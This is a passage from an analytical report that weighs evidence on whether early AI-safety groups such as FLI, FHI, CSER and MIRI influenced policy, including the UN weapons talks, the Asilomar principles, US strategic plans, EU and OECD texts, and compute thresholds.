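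That resolution passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Another passed by 166 to 3 in 2024 and set up informal consultations, but did not order treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2024) attributes this to strong opposition from a few states, especially the United States. A further resolution passed by 164 to 6 in December 2025 and referred to work in Geneva "with a view to future negotiations".

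António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a binding agreement by 2026, and for a while some progress looked possible. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed in September on a text that defined lethal autonomous weapons. At the decisive conference in November, a clear majority of states backed talks on a binding protocol, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold works for Lex International, a group that supports a treaty, but gives a detailed account of how the text changed.

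The Geneva talks work by consensus, so any state can block a decision. On the last night, supporters of a treaty accepted the vaguer word "instrument" in place of "protocol". At about two in the morning, they were still proposing to "negotiate" an instrument containing "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were removed by half past three. The states agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument, without committing to make it binding. They have until 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Tegmark complained there that states were content to talk "for the 14th year", a count that starts before FLI was founded.

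There is still no binding rule on lethal autonomous weapons for anyone to take credit for. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) says AI researchers played "key roles" in getting arms-control groups to take up the issue and in establishing the UN process. Belfield worked at CSER, so this is an insider's view, but it is reasonable if the community includes the robotics experts of 2009. Because the claim relies on counting those experts, it is not evidence about FLI. Universities have claimed influence too, including in a British REF case study titled *Shaping international policy and public debate on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*.

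FLI's letter probably made the campaign more credible, since governments could no longer dismiss it as a worry of people who didn't understand the technology. To show that this affected the talks, an assessor would need evidence that diplomats cited the letter in their speeches, or that a government changed its position soon afterwards and gave the letter as a reason. Even if it did affect the talks, Russia and the United States could have blocked a treaty regardless of how many researchers had signed.

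### The Asilomar Principles

FLI held its next large conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, California. By its own account, staff condensed recommendations from existing reports on AI into a list, which they sent to invitees. Small groups at the conference debated the wording and rewrote it. FLI then polled the participants and kept only the principles that at least 90% of them supported.

The Asilomar attendees approved twenty-three principles covering research, ethics and longer-term issues, ranging from respect for privacy to strict controls on AI that can improve itself. The principles were easy to endorse, but their influence on later policy is hard to trace, because most of the ideas came from earlier reports and the attendees dropped any principle that more than a tenth of them disliked. Sandberg, whose institute took part, describes the Puerto Rico and Asilomar conferences as "influential".

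The principles had one quick success with a legislature. In August 2018 both houses of the California legislature adopted ACR 215, a resolution by Republican Assembly member Kevin Kiley that lists all 23 principles and supports them as guiding values for AI development and policy. The source is beyond dispute because the legislators named it. On the ladder this is adopted wording, and a rare case of a government taking an entire text.

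But a concurrent resolution only records the opinion of the two houses. The governor does not sign it, and it creates no duty, agency or penalty, so a company could ignore all 23 principles without breaking any law. The resolution could still have had an indirect effect if later legislators used it to justify a bill or officials treated it as settled policy. SB 53, which the same legislature passed seven years later, is the obvious place to look for such an effect.

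In the opening section of SB 53, legislators credit a group of experts that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, but do not mention Asilomar or ACR 215. The closest match is the Asilomar principle that developers should plan for catastrophic or existential risks and reduce them in proportion to their expected impact. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", which it defines by the number of casualties, the amount of damage and specific dangers such as help with making biological weapons. None of that detail comes from Asilomar. By 2025, drafters could have found the general idea in SB 1047, the leading companies' own safety policies or the voluntary commitments from the Seoul summit.

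The Asilomar principles were also one of many such statements. In *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena found 84 sets of principles or guidelines, most of them from 2016 or later. Transparency appeared in 73, justice or fairness in 68, and responsibility in 60. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compared 36 prominent documents in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and found fairness in every one.

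These counts allow a rough estimate of how strongly a match in principles suggests influence. Suppose a later policy calls for transparency, as the Asilomar Principles do. The chance of finding transparency in its text would be close to 1 if the drafters had worked from Asilomar, and about 73 ÷ 84, or 0.87, if they had worked from some other guideline. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.15, or 0.6 decibels, which is far too little to change anyone's mind about whether Asilomar influenced the policy. The estimate is crude because drafters do not choose guidelines at random, but a better one would be unlikely to make the match strong evidence of influence.

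A few of the longer-term principles are worth tracing because they were rare in company and government guidelines of the time. The participants warned against assuming an upper limit to what AI could do, wanted strict safety measures for systems that "recursively self-improve or self-replicate", and thought superintelligence should benefit all of humanity instead of one state or organisation.

One of these ideas does resemble a passage in the EU's AI Act. A recital, part of the explanatory text before the binding articles, lists risks from models that copy themselves or train other models. This is stronger evidence of possible influence than anything in SB 53, and FLI lobbied on the Act. But by 2023 researchers were testing whether language models could copy themselves, and EU legislators attribute their list only to "international approaches." The idea is also decades older than Asilomar,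 and Bostrom had discussed it at length in *Superintelligence*. The evidence for a link would be much stronger if an earlier FLI draft contained the same list.

The clearest reuse of the Asilomar principles was by FLI itself. In its pause letter of March 2023, FLI quoted the principle that advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth and called for matching care and resources. It called the principles "widely-endorsed" and said that nobody was planning with such care. FLI was using its earlier consensus as a standard for AI companies, while asking them for much more than the principles had.

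### The 2023 warnings

FLI dated the pause letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. In the letter, FLI asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It also called for new regulators, audits and the tracking of large concentrations of computing power. None of the leading laboratories announced a pause. FLI's website lists 31,810 signatures, slightly fewer than for the weapons letter, which suggests that signature counts are a poor measure of influence.

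The Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence statement in May, was only about a year old. The statement proposed no policy, so company executives who had not signed the pause letter could sign it. The table tracks nine well-known signatories of the January 2015 letter.

| Signed in January 2015 | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Yes | Yes |
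| Stuart Russell | Yes | Yes |
| Elon Musk | Yes | No |
| Geoffrey Hinton | No | Yes |
| Demis Hassabis (DeepMind) | No | Yes |
| Shane Legg (DeepMind) | No | Yes |
| Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI in 2023) | No | Yes |
| Yann LeCun | No | No |
| Jensen Huang (Nvidia) | No | No |

Seven of the nine signed at least one of the 2023 warnings. These people were so prominent that anyone organising a statement about AI in 2023 would have approached most of them, so the overlap does not necessarily reflect the influence of a network. Several had also changed their minds for reasons unrelated to FLI. Hinton said in May 2023 that recent progress had convinced him dangerous AI might be much closer than he had thought, and Bengio described a similar change after ChatGPT. LeCun and Huang show that signing in 2015 did not commit anyone to the later view.

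The evidence is better for the pause letter, because FLI was behind both it and the earlier letters. FLI had eight years' practice in hosting letters, checking signatures and getting publicity. A new group would have struggled to produce a letter of that size so soon after GPT-4. Without FLI, somebody would probably have published a warning that spring, but it might have come later, with fewer famous names or without the demand for a pause.

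The connection with the extinction statement is less direct. The Center thanked David Krueger, then a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, for the idea of a single sentence, and Open Philanthropy had given the Center about $5 million in 2022. Both facts connect the statement to the community that early work had built, but not specifically to FLI's letters. Such a young organization could hardly have recruited so many leading scientists and executives within a year unless some of them already took the subject seriously, but by then ChatGPT had given all of them a reason to.

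The organisers' emails could settle much of this. They would show who approached Hinton, Hassabis and Sam Altman of OpenAI, whether the introductions came through people who had met in Puerto Rico or Asilomar, and how many invitations went to strangers. Signatories could also explain when they first took the risk of extinction seriously, though they may overstate their concern in 2015 now that the subject is respectable.

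Comparing who signed would be more reliable than relying on people's memories. An assessor could use the guest lists for both conferences to find people who accepted an invitation but could not travel. If attendees were much more likely to sign the 2023 warning about extinction than equally senior people in that group, the meetings probably made a difference. Comparing attendees with people who declined would be misleading, because someone who thought the subject silly was unlikely either to attend or to sign.

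## Government strategies and expert groups

FLI's 2015 research letter made no requests of governments, but less than two years later American officials included 60 words from FLI's research priorities in a national strategy. Strategies and guidelines are good places to look for text reuse because governments publish successive editions and often name their sources. Governments can also easily include other people's ideas in these documents because they aren't binding.

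### What safety groups asked the White House for

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, began a study of AI in May 2016. It held workshops, including one on safety and control, and asked the public for comments, receiving 161 responses (White House, 2016). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on technical AI safety, submitted comments and that October published excerpts from 14 of the responses in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

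The safety groups mainly wanted money for research. Bostrom, writing for FHI, listed four topics that were ready for funding:

- supervising an AI system when human feedback is rare
- making sure it does not resist interruption
- stopping it from taking its instructions too literally
- having it infer what people want, which researchers call value learning

Anthony Aguirre of FLI asked for more funding for FLI's priorities, MIRI's agenda and the topics in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that researchers at Google and elsewhere published that June. MIRI's suggestions included designing systems with no incentive to prevent their own shutdown.

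In its full submission, MIRI also recommended "against broad regulatory interventions", because experts were uncertain about AI's future and the technology could save many lives in the near term. It preferred incentives for developers to cooperate, so that they would not cut corners in a race. Crediting this submission with the frontier AI laws of the 2020s would mean crediting MIRI with something it had advised against.

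Sceptics also wrote to the White House. Stephen Smith, writing for the main American association of AI researchers, said that most people in the field doubted the prospect of superintelligence. But Smith also wanted public money for a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". Google and its research laboratory X praised *Concrete Problems*. The US Chamber of Commerce thought that fears of rogue AI rested on a misunderstanding, and Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wanted to leave doomsday scenarios to novelists and school debating clubs. Research on making AI reliable therefore had support from almost every side, but far fewer people wanted the government to think about superintelligence.

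### Where the 2016 wording came from

In October 2016 the US National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, published *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. The plan's chapter on safety and security ends with a paragraph on long-term safety and "value-alignment", meaning that an AI system's goals match what people want.

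The 2016 US National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan said that AI systems might eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", or substantially rewriting their own software. It called for research on software that checks whether a system still behaves as its designers intended, ways of confining a system during testing, value learning, and values that a system provably could not change by modifying itself.

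The drafters cited four works in support of more spending on AI safety and security: *Concrete Problems*; a version of FLI's research priorities by Russell, Daniel Dewey and Tegmark; an article by two senior AI researchers about public worries; and a survey of responses to catastrophic risk by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy. The 60-word quotation is in the ethics chapter and is credited to FLI's open letter. It makes the hard-to-dispute point that building well-behaved systems means deciding what good behaviour is.

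This counts as both a citation and adopted wording on the ladder, and the source of the quotation is certain. The paragraph on self-improvement has no direct attribution, but its vocabulary was rare in government in 2016, and the drafters plainly knew the AI safety literature.

It is less clear that the drafters learned it from the consultation. Of FHI's four topics, only value learning appears by name in the paragraph. Confinement was not one of the four, and MIRI did not mention it, but Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss it at length in their survey. *Concrete Problems* was so widely admired that the drafters would probably have cited it whatever FLI wrote.

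The paragraph may also have come through the task force that drafted the plan. Jason Matheny, one of its two chairs, directed the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, and had earlier worked at FHI. If Matheny or a colleague supplied the paragraph, it owed more to one person's career than to any submission. The task force worked with a coordinating office that belongs to the National Science Foundation, so a freedom-of-information request for the task force's drafts might show where the paragraph came from.

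Without any early work on AI safety, the plan would probably still have had a chapter on reliable and secure systems, since Google and Smith's association both wanted such research. But it would almost certainly have lacked the paragraph on self-improving AI.

Officials did not intend that paragraph to guide policy. A companion report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. The report also accepted that AI able to match people at every kind of thinking was at least decades away. It still supported some research on longer-term capabilities, and discussed how the government might recognise progress towards such AI.

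MIRI called the result "very promising", but Bill Hibbard, an American computer scientist, was less pleased. Officials had written in the report that many people compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) wrote that the first appearance of life on Earth was a better comparison, and that he suspected officials had played AI down to avoid alarming the public.

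President Obama expressed a view similar to the officials' in an interview with *Wired* that autumn. He mentioned having talked to people "like Elon Musk" who worried about superintelligence, and thought it prudent to watch for signs of general intelligence. But he expected later generations to see it coming, and had told his national security team to worry more about near-term dangers. Those who worried about superintelligence clearly had access to the White House, and had persuaded the administration to monitor the problem.

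### What happened to the paragraph

The Trump administration asked for comments on the plan in September 2018 and received nearly 50. None called for removing any of the plan's seven strategies, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019). Officials kept most of the old text and added a new passage at the start of each chapter. They kept the paragraph on self-improvement word for word, along with the four citations and the FLI quotation.

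The paragraph survived a change of president and party, but this is weak evidence that anybody valued it, because officials would probably have kept it whether they cared about it or had never read it. The new passage on safety is stronger evidence, because somebody had to write it. It is mostly about attackers who fool AI systems or corrupt their training data, but it also includes a call for methods of evaluating and containing AI that "scale to match the capability and complexity of AI", which is closer to the concerns of FHI and MIRI.

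In the 2023 edition, officials said they had included "relevant text" from both earlier plans. But in the safety chapter they dropped the paragraph on self-improvement and kept mainly a 2019 passage about considering safety at every stage, from initial design to monitoring a system in use.

Officials had become blunter about the old concern, but they worded it differently, so a search for matching sentences would miss it. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) lists among the long-term risks "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", which might come about through AI that modifies itself. It also mentions "specification gaming", in which a system meets its numerical targets without doing what people wanted. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher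 and co-founder of FLI, had popularised that term with a list of examples in 2018.

| Document | What it contains on advanced AI | Link to early work |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 plan | Four research topics for self-improving systems | Cites safety researchers and quotes FLI |
| 2019 plan | The same paragraph | The same citations and quotation |
| 2023 plan | A new passage that names existential risk | Shared ideas and terms, but the paragraph has gone |
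| 2025 AI Action Plan | Research on interpretability, control and robustness | No distinctive wording |

The 2023 edition came out in May, at the height of the alarm over ChatGPT, and it mentions GPT-4, so work on it continued into that spring. But the request for comments went out in February 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, and a majority of the 60 or so responses touched on ethics or safety. A draft from late 2022 that already contained the words "existential risk" would show that ChatGPT was not the reason for including them.

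One of those responses came from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank that studies extreme risks. In its *RFI Response* (2022), the institute quoted a line from the 2016 plan that called value alignment "an open research area", agreed with it, and asked whose values officials had in mind. It also wanted safety research to keep ahead of more capable systems. Old text can help modestly in this way, because outsiders can quote it to the government and ask for more without first having to show that the subject is respectable.

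### Whether the money followed

The federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, so even a small share redirected towards safety would have been a large sum by the standards of FHI or MIRI. But the plan's signatories stated in its covering letter that the plan did not set research agendas for individual agencies, which would continue to follow their own missions and budgets.

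The 2019 edition lists what agencies had started since 2016 in support of the safety chapter. IARPA's SAILS and TrojAI programmes and GARD, a programme of the military research agency DARPA, dealt with attacks on AI systems. The Department of Transportation had issued guidance on self-driving vehicles, and the Defense Department had promised to lead in "military ethics and AI safety". None of these was a programme on value learning or self-improving systems.

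The list doesn't prove that the plan caused even the security programmes. Researchers had been showing for several years that tiny changes to an image could fool an AI system, which gave defence agencies ample reason to act. Officials drew up the list afterwards by sorting existing programmes under the plan's headings, so it could include agencies that had never read the plan.

A better candidate is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a research grant programme that the National Science Foundation opened in 2023 with some funding from Open Philanthropy. That funding makes the programme a plausible effect of the wider field-building, but Open Philanthropy's offer to share the cost explains the programme better than a paragraph written seven years earlier does.

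For a fairer test, an assessor could search the abstracts of federal grants from 2014 to 2019 for the paragraph's four topics and compare their growth with that of similar topics the drafters left out. If both groups grew at the same rate, the paragraph probably made little difference. The evidence so far suggests that officials carried the text forward but spent little on its topics.

### The plan after 2025

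In April 2025 the second Trump administration asked how it could rewrite the 2023 plan to maintain American "dominance" in AI. The notice, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists many possible priorities, including robustness, security and reliability, but not safety or alignment.

Three months later, part of the older agenda returned under different names. In its AI Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration promised a new research plan that prioritises interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs), control and robustness, and proposed a DARPA programme on the same subjects. The reason it gave was that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to trust in defence and other work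 where lives are at stake.

Early advocates would have welcomed this research, but the wording is weak evidence that they influenced it. The White House had already used the heading "safety and control" when it asked for comments in 2016, and by 2025 several AI companies had large teams working on interpretability. The public comments, available in NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025), may help explain why interpretability and control appeared in July when the April notice had mentioned neither. An assessor could check them to see who asked for what.

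The new research plan seems to have been slow to arrive. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* reports that in January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the head of OSTP, reduced the Action Plan to three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy and exporting American technology. Kratsios had signed the 2019 edition of the research plan, which included a paragraph on self-improving AI.

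Two annual memos on research budgets have appeared in the meantime. The first, for fiscal year 2027, made AI and quantum computing the top priorities, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). The second, for 2028, accompanies the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), which is about military strength and homeland defence.

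Stan (2026) reports in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that in August 2026 OSTP had still not published an AI plan it was due to produce. Stan expected the plan to decide whether models that anyone can download are a national priority. This is probably the research plan promised in the Action Plan, because that promise appears in the section on such models. If so, the 2023 edition had lost the administration's support more than a year before anything replaced it.

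### The European Commission's expert group

European officials gave early advocates a seat on a drafting committee, something American officials had not done. In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to its High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose published member list includes Jaan Tallinn. The group issued draft ethics guidelines that December and a final version in April 2019, and finished its work in 2020.

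Both versions have a short passage on longer-term concerns. In the main text of the draft, the experts listed conscious machines, artificial moral agents, and general AI that improves itself without supervision as examples. They admitted that the passage had been highly controversial within the group. In the final version, they moved the examples to a footnote and added that many people thought them unrealistic. They kept the advice to reassess such concerns regularly because the possible impact was so high.

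Thomas Metzinger, another member of the group, is at least as likely as Tallinn to be the source of this passage. Metzinger, a German philosopher, had warned for years against building machines that might suffer, and conscious AI comes first among the draft's examples. The group's minutes and marked-up drafts could show which of them proposed the text, and whether Tallinn prevented its removal. Without them, we can say only that the group included a safety-minded member and that a weakened version of the passage survived.

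Metzinger described a bigger defeat in *Der Tagesspiegel*, a Berlin newspaper, on the day the final guidelines came out. The group had asked Metzinger and a machine-learning specialist from the retailer Zalando to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. These included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI that people could no longer understand or control. By Metzinger's account, the chair, a former president of Nokia, gently asked whether the phrase "non-negotiable" could be removed. Members from industry, and others who wanted a more positive document, then insisted on dropping the term "red lines", and the published draft listed only "critical concerns".

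Metzinger was on the losing side and wrote in anger, calling the result "ethics washing", so the account's claims about motives need independent support. The published texts fit its main claim, since both list concerns but no prohibitions. Metzinger was also admitting failure, which makes the account more credible than a claim of success would be.

In June 2019 the same expert group revived one of the red lines in a stronger form, recommending a ban on the mass scoring of individuals. The AI Act has prohibited certain kinds of social scoring since February 2025. That puts the idea on the top rung of the ladder, but the group's share of the credit is uncertain, because civil-liberties campaigns and alarm about China's social credit system also added to the pressure for a ban. The Act doesn't include the other two red lines. It excludes military systems, and it doesn't ban AI on the ground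 that people can't control it.

A recital in the Act adopts wording from the guidelines and names the expert group as the source. It summarises the group's seven principles, which include human oversight, technical robustness and transparency. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to put a similar list into an article of the law, but the final negotiations left it in a recital, where it creates no duties of its own.

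The expert group therefore influenced at least the Act's vocabulary, and probably the subjects it covers. None of the seven principles depends on a belief that AI might threaten human survival, and that recital does not include the longer-term concerns. It would be a mistake to credit Tallinn with the group's success, since the other 51 members could claim the same credit. Doing so would also not support CSER's separate claim about the Commission's 2020 White Paper. Any claim of influence on the Act's later duties for general-purpose models needs separate evidence.

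### The OECD's definition of an AI system

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that agrees common policy standards, adopted principles on AI in May 2019. The principles defined an AI system, and the OECD's members revised that definition in November 2023. A month later, EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act, which defines an AI system in almost the same words.

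| Part of the definition | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "Human-defined" | "Explicit or implicit" | "Explicit or implicit" |
| How the system works | No mention of inference | Infers outputs from its input | Infers outputs from its input |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus content | The same, plus content |
| Change after release | Not mentioned | Systems vary in how far they adapt | Systems may adapt |

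This is the clearest case of text reuse in the section, and the wording became part of a binding rule. The legislators also stated in a recital that the definition should align closely with the work of international organisations. The match therefore shows beyond reasonable doubt that the OECD influenced the Act, but how far Stuart Russell influenced the OECD is much harder to establish.

In 2019 the OECD's experts described an AI system as something that perceives its environment, works out what to do and acts. This is close to the description in the textbook that Russell wrote with Peter Norvig, which generations of computer scientists have studied. A textbook that widely used would influence almost any definition written by experts, so the resemblance does not show that Russell helped to draft this one or that the OECD shared his worries about losing control of AI.

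Russell's part in the 2023 revision is on record. That November, the OECD published an explanation of the changes that he wrote with Karine Perset of the OECD's staff and Marko Grobelnik, a Slovenian AI researcher. They explained that an AI system's objectives may be implicit, for example when the system can learn new ones, so "human-defined" was no longer accurate. That fits Russell's longstanding argument that machines may pursue goals their designers did not intend.

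The explanation makes it very likely that Russell contributed to the revision. We can't tell from it who proposed the change to "objectives", though minutes or successive drafts could settle that. The revision came nearly four years after the period ended, so it isn't early work itself. At most it is an indirect effect of early work, if Russell's reputation from earlier years was one reason the OECD listened to him.

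The counterfactual influence on the law was probably small. The EU needed a definition and wanted one its trading partners would accept, so it would very likely have taken the OECD's wording no matter who wrote it. ChatGPT had also made the old version look dated, because "content" was missing from the list of outputs. The change to "objectives" may matter in borderline cases where a company argues that its product is ordinary software, but it does not require anyone to make a system's objectives safe.

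### A chapter that disappeared

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes technical standards, gave safety advocates more control over a text than the Commission or the OECD did. In 2016, while preparing *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long guide to the ethics of autonomous systems, it set up a committee on general and superintelligent AI. Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Richard Mallah of FLI chaired the committee.

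The committee had its own chapter in the drafts of December 2016 and December 2017. Its members warned there that more capable systems would bring harder safety problems, and that developers would struggle to add safety to a system they had designed without it. The IEEE's first full edition, published in March 2019, has no chapter on the subject.

The final edition suggests that the editors dropped the text, although they may have moved some of its ideas into other chapters. An assessor who looked only at the drafts would count the work as a success, because one of the world's largest engineering bodies had adopted its wording. In 2017 the IEEE also began work on P7009, a standard for fail-safe design in autonomous systems. Its drafts would be the best place to look for anything that survived, but engineers were designing machines to fail safely long before anyone worried about superintelligence,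 so only distinctive wording would be strong evidence of influence.

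## Research reports and the rules for frontier models

The IEEE's editors could drop a chapter they did not want, but FHI and its allies controlled the content of the reports they published themselves. These reports had no official standing, so they mattered only if companies or governments took up their ideas. The best known, published in February 2018, dealt with the misuse of AI. The most specific rule that may have come from this research is the compute threshold, which now helps determine which models fall under Californian and European law.

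### The malicious-use report

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) examined how people might deliberately use AI to do harm within about five years. The report began with a workshop in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017, chaired by Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of CSER. On the first day, participants heard talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, then discussed possible attacks and defences. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which measures seemed useful and practical. The report had 26 authors, including Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei of OpenAI.

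They made four recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers on the misuse of AI.
- AI researchers should let the possibility of misuse affect what they work on, and alert the right people when they foresee harmful uses.
- The field should borrow good practice from areas with more experience of such problems, such as computer security.
- A wider range of people should take part in the discussion.

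Almost any later AI policy is consistent with the first and last of these recommendations, so a match is weak evidence that the report had an influence. Brundage and colleagues said they mainly wanted to draw attention to subjects for further study. They also warned policymakers against measures that would hold back research without comparable benefits. They left out accidents and races between developers, so the report was not about existential risk.

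The more specific ideas appear as research questions, many of them in an appendix. One was a "Blade Runner law" that would require AI systems to identify themselves to the people they interact with. The EU's AI Act now contains a similar duty, but the law professor Tim Wu had already proposed one in a July 2017 *New York Times* article, which Brundage and colleagues cite. Another question was whether protecting whistleblowers might help to prevent misuse. SB 53 protects employees who blow the whistle, but such laws covered many industries long before 2018.

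The University of Cambridge lists two official citations, footnote 9 in the House of Lords report on AI and footnote 3 in a report on AI standards from a programme led by the US Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Both belong on the citation rung of the ladder. The Lords also proposed that applicants for research money show awareness of possible misuse. This proposal resembles the second recommendation and came only two months after it, but the citation is probably unrelated to it, because the University of Oxford places the proposal in paragraphs 321 and 329, far from footnote 9.

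### OpenAI's decision on GPT-2

In its case study, Cambridge makes the bolder claim that OpenAI delayed publishing some of its results in early 2019 "in accordance with the CSER recommendation".

The results concerned GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing in fairly convincing prose. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 and published the research paper at once, but released only the smallest of four versions. That version had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, while the largest had 1.5 billion. OpenAI said people might use the larger versions to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released the second version in May, the third in August and the largest in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer scientists from Brown University had built and released their own copy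 of the largest model.

Cambridge's description is therefore wrong in two ways. OpenAI delayed releasing its trained models, not its results, and delay was not one of the report's four recommendations. Brundage and colleagues asked whether it "might" be appropriate to withhold or delay some findings, and wrote that they wanted to encourage discussion rather than propose a specific solution.

OpenAI's decision still fits the report well. The appendix describes openness as a scale from a vague description of an achievement to a trained model with instructions for using it. OpenAI at first stopped partway along that scale, then moved further in stages. But the fit is weak evidence that the report influenced the decision, because some of the same people were responsible for both. Clark and Amodei helped write the report, held senior posts at OpenAI and signed the GPT-2 announcement. Brundage,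 who left FHI in August 2018 and joined OpenAI, also signed it.

The concern was also older than the report. Bostrom had published an article on the strategic implications of openness in AI in 2017, and OpenAI said in its April 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much it published. If the report had never appeared, Clark and Amodei would have had much the same worries about GPT-2. FHI more plausibly influenced OpenAI by training Brundage, whom OpenAI later hired, but that is an effect of field-building, and OpenAI might have chosen a staged release without him.

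The only supporting evidence Cambridge lists is a statement from a programme lead at the Partnership on AI, the industry body. That person could confirm that CSER staff later helped the Partnership with its work on publication norms, but was poorly placed to know why OpenAI had acted. A statement from OpenAI would have been stronger evidence, and an internal memo from the weeks before the announcement would be stronger still.

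### From publication norms to safety frameworks

The decision started an argument among AI researchers, some of whom accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. It also led to practical work. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, asked authors to discuss the possible harms of their research. The conference had other reasons to do so, since a group of computer scientists had called for such a requirement in March 2018. In 2021, the Partnership on AI published recommendations for responsible publication. These measures were voluntary and were not government policy.

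Policy work from before 2020 may have influenced government policy through the safety frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023 and Google DeepMind published in 2024. In each framework, the company names the dangerous abilities it will test for and the safeguards it will need if a model has them. OpenAI had set no such test in advance for GPT-2, and its decision covered only release, while the frameworks also cover protecting a model from theft. The main link is again the people involved, because Amodei and Clark left OpenAI to help found Anthropic.

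These policies also had more immediate causes. The testing organisation now called METR promoted the idea in 2023, and the British government asked leading companies to publish their policies before the Bletchley summit. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in 2026 descends more directly from the GPT-2 decision, although by then companies had ordinary commercial reasons to keep their models to themselves.

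SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Tracing that requirement back to the malicious-use report involves several plausible links, and a chain of such links is often improbable as a whole. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 40% chance that the report influenced the GPT-2 decision, a 30% chance that the decision then influenced the frameworks, and a 90% chance that the frameworks then influenced SB 53. The chance that all three links held is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 11%.

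### The thresholds and their wording

Executive Order 14110 set its compute threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Companies training a model above that threshold had to tell the government and share the results of their safety tests. The order set a lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, and a separate one for large computing clusters.

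SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower, and presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk. A developer can dispute this presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The link between the executive order and California's SB 53 is well documented. CSIS traces the state thresholds to the order, and SB 53 repeats the order's number and its awkward phrase "integer or floating-point operations", which also appeared in the vetoed SB 1047. Wording this odd is strong evidence of copying. It is harder to establish where the White House got the threshold.

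### RAND and the executive order

RAND, a large American think tank that has advised the government since the 1940s, may be part of the answer. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), an interview with the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon, describes how RAND's head, Jason Matheny, and its senior information scientist, Jeff Alstott, came directly from posts in the Biden White House. Bordelon had reported that RAND staff shaped parts of the order, and he had obtained a recording of a meeting where other employees expressed concern about RAND's AI work.

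According to Best of AI's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role*, a summary of Bordelon's original report, RAND advanced provisions that included the reporting requirements for powerful AI systems. The evidence was that recording and an AI researcher's account. The reporting requirements depend on the compute threshold.

Accounts differ on how much RAND contributed to the order. In a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), the committee's senior Republican, Ted Cruz, cited Politico's finding that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section that contains the reporting duties. According to Cruz, a RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND has also said that Matheny had no role in writing the order. Cruz wanted to show that outside interests had captured the policy, and RAND had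 an interest in appearing to give neutral technical help. Because both agree that RAND was involved, that claim is fairly safe.

Cruz also argued that the order included all six recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. President Biden signed the order only six weeks later. If Alstott's colleagues were already helping with the drafts, he may have been recommending things he knew the White House was planning, so the match could reflect influence in either direction.

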